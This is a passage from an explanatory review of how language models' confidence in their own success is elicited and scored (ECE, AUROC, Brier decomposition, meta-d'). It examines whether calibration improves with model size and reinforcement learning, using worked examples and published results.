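# Whether language models' forecasts of their own success improve with scale and reasoning training

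## What it means for a model to predict its own success, and how such predictions are scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question or write a program, and it can also give a probability that its answer or program is correct. Researchers disagree about whether these probabilities become more accurate as models grow larger and go through further training, partly because they measure several different things and call them all confidence.

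*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) uses one prompt before a model answers a question and another afterwards. In the first, the model sees only the question and is told to estimate its likelihood of solving it, from 0 to 100%, without attempting a solution. In the second, it sees the question and its own answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 2024 has, and the model gives 80% before the attempt, answers 12, and then gives 90%. The correct answer is 16, so the 90% was badly wrong. One attempt isn't enough to judge the 80%. If the same model reaches 16 in fourteen of twenty fresh attempts, the ideal forecast was about 70%, and 80% was not far off.

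The two prompts ask for different probabilities. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the thinking trace (the working that some models write before they answer), $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c$ the outcome, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In the notation of Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, the two quantities are

$$P(c=1 \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

An in-advance forecast estimates $P(c=1 \mid x)$, the probability of success across all the attempts the model might make at the task. After-answer confidence estimates $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$, the probability that one existing attempt is correct. For an ideal forecaster, the in-advance forecast equals the average after-answer confidence over all possible attempts. For example, a perfect judge of the twenty answers above would give 1 to the fourteen correct answers and 0 to the other six, which averages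 to 0.7.

The two estimates therefore have different best possible scores. If a model has a 0.7 chance of answering a question correctly, a perfect forecast made before answering is 0.7. That forecast is off by 0.3 when the model succeeds and by 0.7 when it fails, so its expected squared error is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. A perfect judgement made after the answer has an error of zero. We should therefore expect a lower error after the answer than before it, and the difference alone is little evidence of how good the earlier forecast was.

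Accurate forecasts matter most when a failed attempt does harm, for example by wasting money or hours of computing, or by damaging a live system. A model that overestimates its chances will start tasks it should have declined or passed to someone else, and a confidence score produced after the failure is too late to inform that decision.

Papers use different names for these predictions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separate "in-advance" from "after-the-fact" estimates. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, use the term "prospective confidence", which they elicit from the task description alone, before the model acts. Kale borrows "feeling of knowing" from the psychology of memory. In papers that use "confidence" without a qualifier, the word usually means confidence in an answer already given.

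Two cases blur the line between a forecast made before answering and confidence reported afterward. The first is a task with many steps, such as when an agent runs commands and reads their output until it has repaired a piece of software. Barkan and colleagues ask for a new estimate after every step, so each estimate depends on what has happened so far as well as on the task. The second is a short problem given to a model that writes a hidden thinking trace. The model can solve the problem in that trace even when it is asked only for a forecast or told not to solve it, and the number it then reports is after-answer confidence. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the thinking budget to zero for single-step coding tasks.

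### Ways of reading a forecast

The most direct method is to ask the model for its stated confidence, a probability that it writes out, usually as a number from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Asking works before or after the attempt and needs only the model's text, which is often all that a commercial provider exposes. But the stated number is itself generated text, so it is subject to habits of wording. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, vary the scale itself because models tend to write a few round numbers and leave most of the range unused.

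Token probabilities avoid the written number. At each position the network computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter "B" serves directly as confidence in option B. Free text is harder. One can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer $\hat{a}$, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) sets out:

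$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(\hat{a}_t \mid x, z, \hat{a}_{<t}).$$

But the product of the token probabilities measures confidence in one exact wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. These answers mean the same thing, but the probability of that meaning is split among them.

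Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by posing the judgement as a multiple-choice question. They showed the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of the "True" option. This probability, called P(True), is a form of after-answer confidence.

Answer agreement, which Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic confidence, is measured by sampling $n$ answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share in the largest group, $f^*/n$. If fourteen of twenty attempts at the divisor question give 16, four give 12 and two give 8, agreement is 0.7. It would also be 0.7 if fourteen attempts gave the wrong answer, 12, so agreement is a good estimate of correctness only for a model that rarely repeats the same wrong answer.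 Agreement describes the question more than any single answer, but it is not an in-advance forecast because the model has to attempt the question first.

A trained output head is a small extra layer that computes one number from the network's internal state. Kadavath and colleagues used one to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. A question with 20 correct answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training set 20 times labeled "known" and 10 times labeled "not known", so the head learned to output about two thirds for it. They trained the whole network along with the head. P(IK) is a true forecast, made before the model answers, but a high score shows only that a model can learn to predict its success, not that it does so when a user asks.

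Forecasts can also be inferred from choices. Barkan and colleagues offer a model a series of work contracts, each paying $1 for a solved coding task and charging $1 for a failed one. With a success probability of $p$, the expected profit is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so a profit-maximising model should accept whenever $p$ exceeds one half. With a reward of $g$ and a penalty of $l$, the threshold becomes $l/(g+l)$. Choices are the behaviour people care about, but each one shows only whether the model's estimate is above or below the threshold. They also depend on the model's attitude to risk, since a risk-averse model may decline a task it gives a 60% chance of solving. Barkan and colleagues therefore ask for a stated probability alongside each decision, which lets them distinguish risk aversion from a low estimate of success.

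Declining to answer, which researchers call abstention, is the same sort of choice and can happen at either moment. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that has learned to decline from a system in which the model always answers and a separate confidence score determines whether the user sees the answer.

### Scoring ten forecasts

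The table below holds an invented set of ten tasks with one in-advance forecast for each. An outcome of 1 is a success.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast $p_i$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Outcome $c_i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Overconfidence is the simplest quantity, the mean forecast minus the actual success rate:

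$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

The model's forecasts average 0.7 and it passes half the tasks, so it is overconfident by 0.2. If the average forecast minus the pass rate were negative, the model would be underconfident.

Calibration asks for more. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the tasks that receive a forecast of $q$, a share $q$ succeed, and this holds for every $q$:

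$$P(c=1 \mid p=q) = q.$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a weather forecaster: of all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should be rainy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the forecasts into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, takes the gap between mean forecast and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of tasks in it:

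$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the success rate in the bin and $\text{conf}$ the mean forecast. With five bins of equal width, the ten tasks fall into four groups. The model succeeds on three of the four tasks at 0.9, a gap of 0.15, and on one of the three at 0.7, a gap of 0.37. It fails both tasks at 0.5, a gap of 0.5, and succeeds on the single task at 0.3, a gap of 0.7. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the tasks gives an ECE of $0.06 + 0.11 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.34$. This exceeds the overconfidence of 0.2 because the forecast of 0.3 was too low, while forecasts in the other groups were too high on average. The low forecast cancels part of the other errors in the plain difference of averages but adds to them in the ECE.

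The ECE also depends on how the forecasts are binned. If the same forecasts are split into two bins, one up to and including 0.5 and one above it, the ECE falls to 0.20. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, which is reasonable for thousands of questions, but here it would put one task in each bin and raise the ECE to 0.46. ECE values from studies that bin differently are therefore hard to compare, especially when test sets are small or models give only a few round numbers.

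Discrimination is a separate property: whether the tasks a model will pass get higher forecasts than the tasks it will fail. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of successes that lie above a threshold against the share of failures above it, for every possible threshold. The area has a plainer meaning, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes as

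$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the forecast for a randomly drawn success and $p^{-}$ the forecast for a randomly drawn failure. Ties count half. The ten tasks contain five successes and five failures, hence 25 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 14 of them, the two are tied in 5, and the failure has the higher forecast in 6. The AUROC is $(14 + 2.5)/25 = 0.66$, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

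The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

The five successes contribute 0.61 and the five failures 2.29, so the score is $2.90/10 = 0.29$. Calculating it doesn't require grouping forecasts into bins. If a task's true success probability is $q$, the expected squared error of a forecast $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$, so a forecaster can't expect to improve its score by reporting a probability above or below its actual estimate. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and splitting it into parts separates the two.

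The measures can rank forecasts differently. Suppose we lower each of the ten forecasts by 20 percentage points, or replace them all with 50%. The last column of the next table gives the total profit under the $1 contracts if the model accepts every task with a forecast above 50%.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE, five bins | AUROC | Brier | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.29 | $1 |
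| Each lowered by 0.2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.25 | $2 |
| 0.5 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $0 |

Forecasting 50% for every task brings both overconfidence and ECE to zero and beats the original forecasts on the Brier score, but it does not distinguish one task from another, so neither overconfidence nor ECE is enough on its own. Lowering every forecast removes the overconfidence and doubles the profit, but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A claim that one model has better self-assessment than another means little unless the measure is specified.

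Studies of abstention often report coverage, the share of tasks the model attempts, and risk, the failure rate among those tasks. If the model attempts only the tasks with a forecast of 0.9, coverage is 0.4 and risk is 0.25. If it also attempts the tasks with a forecast of 0.7, coverage rises to 0.7 and risk to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparing two systems is fair only at equal coverage, because a system can reduce its errors by answering less.

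Studies also differ in the outcome they score a forecast against. Most use a single attempt, but Kadavath and colleagues score P(IK) against the share of 30 sampled answers that are correct. This share comes closer to the probability that an in-advance forecast is meant to estimate. AUROC requires a yes-or-no outcome, so for that metric they count a question as known when more than half of the samples are correct.

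### Training stages and the meanings of scale

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. This stage uses most of the computing and produces a base model, which is fluent and broadly knowledgeable but has not learned to follow requests. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as shaping how a model responds more than adding new ability.

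Preference training then makes the model more likely to give responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses, and a second network, the reward model, which is trained to imitate human judges, scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks instead of human preferences. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and software checks the result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the coding model Mellum 2 was trained with RLVR rather than RLHF because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model and the noise it would add. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each prompt,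 and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The standard reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the model's stated confidence. Some developers add a reward for accurate confidence, with a target that depends on when the model is asked for it.

A reasoning model is trained to write a long thinking trace before it answers, and RLVR is usually a large part of that training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one such pipeline in full. The pipeline produces three versions of a single base model: Think, which writes traces; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to RLVR. Think and Instruct both go through instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

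The order of the training stages also varies. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put RLVR before DPO when training the Swiss model family Apertus, and users can turn thinking on or off in the same model. Two studies that compare a model before and after reinforcement learning may therefore start with models that have had quite different prior training.

"Scale" is an equally loose term that often means the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. Kadavath and colleagues compare models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters that share an architecture and were pretrained on the same amount of text, which isolates the effect of size about as well as any comparison can. Counting parameters is less simple for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Among the models that Dai and Wang test, Llama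 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion, but both use 17 billion for each token.

Scale can also mean training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. A model with more parameters is not always trained on more text. When Xu and colleagues extended Apertus, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion additional tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion.

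In studies done outside the laboratories that train the models, greater scale often just means a newer and more capable release. Companies often keep parameter counts secret, so Barkan and colleagues order each company's models by their average score on four benchmarks. Suvarna and colleagues compare frontier models with small ones, defined as models that can run quickly on a consumer device, which in practice means below about 10 billion parameters. Such comparisons cover the models that people use, but they cannot show whether size, data or later training caused a difference, because a new release usually changes all three at once.

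## Telling better self-assessment apart from better performance

Larger and further-trained models usually solve more tasks, and that alone can improve their calibration scores. For example, a model might forecast a 90% chance of success on every task. At first it passes half of them. After more training it passes 85%, still forecasting 90% each time. Its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.05, and its Brier score falls from $0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41$ to $0.85 \times 0.1^2 + 0.15 \times 0.9^2 = 0.13$. Its AUROC is 0.5 both times, because its successes and failures all received the same forecast.

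The drop in ECE is real, since anyone who relies on the 90% forecast is now less misled. But it depends on the tasks, and if the improved model still forecast 90% on a harder set and passed only half, its ECE would return to 0.40. The forecasts never indicated which tasks the model would fail. In some studies of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, AUROC even falls along with ECE.

### Splitting the Brier score

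The meteorologist Allan Murphy devised a way to split the Brier score that makes this visible, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend it to psychologists who study people's confidence. The algebra is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. Group the tasks by forecast. Let $p_k$ be the forecast in group $k$, $w_k$ the group's share of all tasks, $q_k$ its success rate, and $\bar{y}$ the success rate overall. The mean squared error within one group is

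$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaging over the groups, and rewriting the last term around $\bar{y}$, splits the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, a squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, which is higher when the groups differ more in their success rates. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which depends only on the model's overall success rate. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

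The model that always gives 90% has a single group, whose success rate is the overall rate, so its resolution is zero:

$$0.41 = 0.16 - 0 + 0.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.13 = 0.0025 - 0 + 0.1275.$$

About 0.16 of the 0.28 improvement comes from accuracy moving closer to the fixed forecast. The other 0.12 comes from the outcomes, which vary less when most are successes, and none comes from resolution.

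Resolution doesn't depend on whether higher forecasts go with higher success rates. Among the ten invented tasks scored earlier, the two with a forecast of 0.5 both failed and the one with a forecast of 0.3 succeeded. Both groups add to the resolution despite being in the wrong order, because each group's success rate is far from the average. AUROC falls when the order is wrong, so it helps to have both numbers. The split of the Brier score into parts is also exact only when all forecasts in a group are equal. When *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied it to stated confidence in ten bins, the combined parts differed from the true Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006.

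ECE does not measure resolution, which is why the constant 50% forecast in the earlier table could have an ECE of zero. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares a constant forecaster with an informative one, using an invented example in which models state their confidence after answering. Model A states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A has the better ECE, at zero against 0.16, but model B has the better Brier score, at 0.074 against 0.09.

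Real confidence signals can have similar calibration error but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly equal ECEs for stated confidence (0.036), a signal from the model's internal state (0.037) and consensus among the model's answers (0.043), but consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ECEs cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is rough.

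### Small models with a nearly fixed level of confidence

Some real models come close to the hypothetical constant forecaster. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 1,271 test questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and 617 from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. In response to a single prompt, they gave an answer letter and then a whole number for confidence, so the study measured after-answer confidence.

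| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
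| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets. Shen concludes that calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models expressed more doubt. The Gemma models on ARC-Challenge show this most clearly. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and ECE add up to its mean confidence. For the three Gemma models, the sums are 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, while accuracy rises from 25.5% to 89.2%. ECE falls by nine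 tenths, and AUROC does not change.

The Qwen models fit the account less well. Their AUROC rises from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA, so the larger ones separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across many models and methods. Even the best figure in Shen's table is below that range.

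Shen also shows that a model's ECE can fall without the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Platt scaling uses a smooth curve, fitted here on 200 practice questions, to convert stated confidence into a success rate. It cut the smallest Qwen model's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.497 to 0.022, matching the uncorrected ECE of a model 28 times its size. The smaller model's AUROC stayed at 0.522, because a curve that always rises cannot change how the answers rank by confidence.

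The order in which confidence ranks answers matters when someone uses it to decide which answers to accept. Shen looked for confidence thresholds that would keep errors below 20% with a statistical guarantee, and found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. One was Qwen2.5 14B on ARC-Challenge, which answered 99.8% of the questions with an error rate of 8.1%. Its error rate without a threshold was 8.2%, so it met the target because it was already accurate, and its confidence contributed almost nothing. On TruthfulQA, the same model's confidence was more useful. It answered 43.6% of the questions, and its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%.

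These results cover only multiple-choice questions and small, compressed models, though median confidence stayed at 0.90 to 0.95 when Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models on TruthfulQA.

### How AUROC misleads

AUROC isn't affected by the overall level of confidence, so rising accuracy can't improve it in the way it improves ECE. But it depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of success on half the tasks in a test and a 0.1 chance on the other half. If it forecasts both chances exactly, its AUROC is 0.90. Further training then raises its chance on the hard tasks to 0.6. If it again forecasts both chances exactly, its AUROC is 0.70. The score fell because the tasks had become more alike in difficulty for this model, even though no forecast made in advance could have done better in either case.

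*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example for confidence scores attached to answers. A model answers each of two questions ten times. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten answers have a confidence score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten answers have a confidence score of 0. The AUROC pooled over the twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. An in-advance forecast is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can only separate questions from each other. After-answer confidence can also separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, but a high pooled AUROC does not show that it does.

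Zhou and colleagues tested four scores, each computed from a response's token probabilities, in five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. In every model, every score was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to chance at the second task. Pooling whole test sets causes the same problem on a larger scale, since a score can do well merely by being lower on the harder sets. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) therefore warns against a single AUROC over four sets of questions on which accuracy ranges from about 0.4 to over 0.8.

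High accuracy causes a different problem, because AUROC compares successes with failures and an accurate model produces few failures. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports a pilot in which five GPT models read invented case descriptions and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive impairment caused by depression. Each model gave its confidence together with its diagnosis. There were 45 cases in three wordings each, and 108 of the 135 trials had a correct answer to score against. The error counts in the table are calculated from the accuracy.

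| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 trials | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

AUROC did not rise steadily with capability. gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC, and gpt-5-nano had the lowest AUROC of the three. Nazzal reads this as a reason to measure confidence directly instead of inferring its quality from a model's capability. That advice is sound, but the ranking is weak evidence because the figure for gpt-4.1-mini rests on four errors, some of which may be the same case in different wordings.

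AUROC could not be computed for gpt-5.5 because the model had no failures. Its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence in each case, and averaged 78.6%. Without failures, the uncertainty and resolution terms of the Brier score are both zero, so the model's score of 0.063 is entirely reliability error from underconfidence, and a constant forecast of 100% would have earned a perfect score of 0.

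AUROC also falls when a model reports few distinct numbers. Suppose a model's internal estimates are 0.94 and 0.92 for two tasks it will pass, and 0.91 and 0.88 for two it will fail. The AUROC is 1. If the model rounds to the nearest 0.1, all four estimates become 0.9 and the AUROC is 0.5. Dai and Wang found that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. A change in AUROC between two versions of a model may therefore come from a change in how the model reports numbers. Such a change matters to a user who sees only the reported number, but it is not evidence that the underlying estimate has improved.

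### Corrections for performance, and their gaps

The most direct way to separate self-assessment from performance is to hold performance fixed. In perception experiments, researchers can adjust the difficulty until everyone does equally well, then compare AUROCs. With language models, they can select tasks on which two models have the same accuracy, or change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did the latter in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, training GPT-4.1-mini on confidence targets derived from its own repeated answers. Across three test sets, the ECE of its after-answer confidence fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while accuracy changed by only 0.01. Better performance can't explain that gain, though some of it may reflect the wider range of numbers the model used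 after training.

Equal average accuracy is not enough to make AUROCs comparable, because AUROC also depends on how success rates vary across tasks. A model can pass half of a test because it has a 0.5 chance on every task, or because it has a 0.9 chance on half the tasks and a 0.1 chance on the rest. Perfect forecasts made before each attempt would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the first test and 0.9 on the second. Researchers would have to match the whole spread of success rates, which takes repeated attempts at every task. Selecting tasks to equalize accuracy also changes the test's content, since a stronger model needs harder tasks. Pairs of different models that already have equal accuracy avoid that selection, and they are more useful for testing whether a forecast is about the model or about the task.

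Another approach compares the forecasts with the base rate, the model's overall success rate. A forecaster that gives the base rate for every task has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term, so one can define

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The model that always gives 90% has a skill of $-0.64$ at 50% accuracy and $-0.02$ at 85%. It still appears to improve, but its skill never rises above zero, which is correct for forecasts that carry no information. In other cases, skill can be too harsh. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a trained output head that scored 0.16, no better than a constant forecast, because its resolution of 0.064 and its reliability error of 0.07 almost cancelled out. Its scores did separate successes from failures, and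 recalibration could have made use of that. Skill also doesn't control for the spread of difficulty, and near perfect accuracy the denominator is so small that a few errors determine the result.

Cacioli measures the information that confidence gives about correctness as a share of the total uncertainty about correctness. This measure needs no recalibration and is zero for any constant forecast. He applied it to the token probabilities of answers from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, over 224,000 trials. Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which more accurate models had less informative confidence. But correcting for performance works only if answers are marked accurately, and Cacioli then found that his automatic marking had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed on longer sentences. With better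 marking, the rank correlation weakened from $-1$ to $-0.8$ on one dataset and vanished on the other.

Psychologists' best-known correction comes from signal detection theory, which describes an observer who must choose between two options using noisy evidence. $d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the evidence typical of each option. At $d' = 0$ the observer is guessing, so no confidence rating could distinguish correct answers from errors. As $d'$ grows, correct answers tend to rest on stronger evidence than errors do, so the AUROC of even an ideal observer's confidence ratings rises when the task gets easier.

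Meta-$d'$ turns this around. It is the $d'$ at which an ideal observer would produce the confidence ratings that the real observer gave. Dividing the two gives the M-ratio:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the choices, and 0.7 means that they reflect 70% of it. In Nazzal's pilot, gpt-4.1-nano had a $d'$ of 3.46 and a meta-$d'$ of 1.07, which gives an M-ratio of 0.31. Its AUROC of almost 0.88 is less impressive given how easy the task was. Nazzal treats the estimate as exploratory because the model made so few errors.

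The M-ratio removes most of the effect of difficulty, at least in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large sets of human data from two-choice tasks. From the hardest condition to the easiest, AUROC rose by 2.3 standard deviations and meta-$d'$ by 2.5, while the M-ratio fell by 0.2. However, people's M-ratios on different days correlated at only about 0.4, even with 400 trials a day. The M-ratio also shifted somewhat with people's general level of confidence.

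For language models, the larger problem is that the M-ratio may not apply at all. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues for using the meta-$d'$ framework with AI systems whenever possible. Cacioli replies, in effect, that it is often not possible, because an open-ended question offers no choice between two options and so has no $d'$ of the required kind. Computing $d'$ from the table of confidence and correctness instead means that both quantities come from the same data, so the ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli's own first version had this flaw. The formula that Dai and Wang give for meta-$d'$ actually matches an older measure, type 2 $d'$, which Fleming and Lau reject because it assumes the wrong distributions. Forecasts made in advance also fit the theory poorly, because its ideal observer rates a choice it has already made.

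A last option is to count calibration error only where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

Counting only overconfidence suits cases where a failed attempt does far more harm than a missed opportunity. The resulting one-sided error can be much smaller than the total error. In Nazzal's pilot, gpt-4.1-nano averaged 78.4% confidence against 93.5% accuracy in the main analysis, so most of its error was underconfidence. With trials grouped by type of case, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20, and overconfidence accounts for only 0.02 of that. All of the 0.02 comes from moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, where accuracy was 44% and confidence 73%. But the one-sided error doesn't correct for rising accuracy. For the model that always gives 90%, it falls from 0.40 to 0.05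 as accuracy rises, exactly as ECE does. A model that forecasts 0% for every task also gets a perfect score.

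## What theory predicts about pretraining and about rewards for correct answers

Pretraining penalises a model when its probabilities differ from how often things occur in text. A reward for correct answers includes no such penalty. Theorists have used this difference to explain why base models might be calibrated and why later training might undo that calibration. Most of their results concern the probabilities that a model assigns to its own responses. Applying them to forecasts that the model writes out requires extra assumptions.

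### How predicting text could produce calibration

In pretraining, the loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues ask what happens if a base model is too sure of its answers. Take all the questions on which its answer agreement is 70%, meaning that 70% of its probability falls on different wordings of one answer, and suppose this top answer is right on only 60% of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3. The top answer then has 60% and the rest have 40%. The loss rises by $\ln(7/6) = 0.154$ where the top answer is right and falls by $\ln(4/3) = 0.288$ where it is wrong, so on average it changes by

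$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 = -0.023.$$

The shift lowers the loss without adding knowledge about any question. Training that minimises the loss should therefore produce this shift and close other gaps between confidence and accuracy in the same way.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, made this idea precise for yes-or-no predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues extended it to language models. Let $c$ be the model's agreement on a question, and let $a$ be 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correction $\tau$ assigns an adjustment to each level of confidence. It multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales so that all probabilities sum to 1. Applying a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the correction changes the loss on one question by

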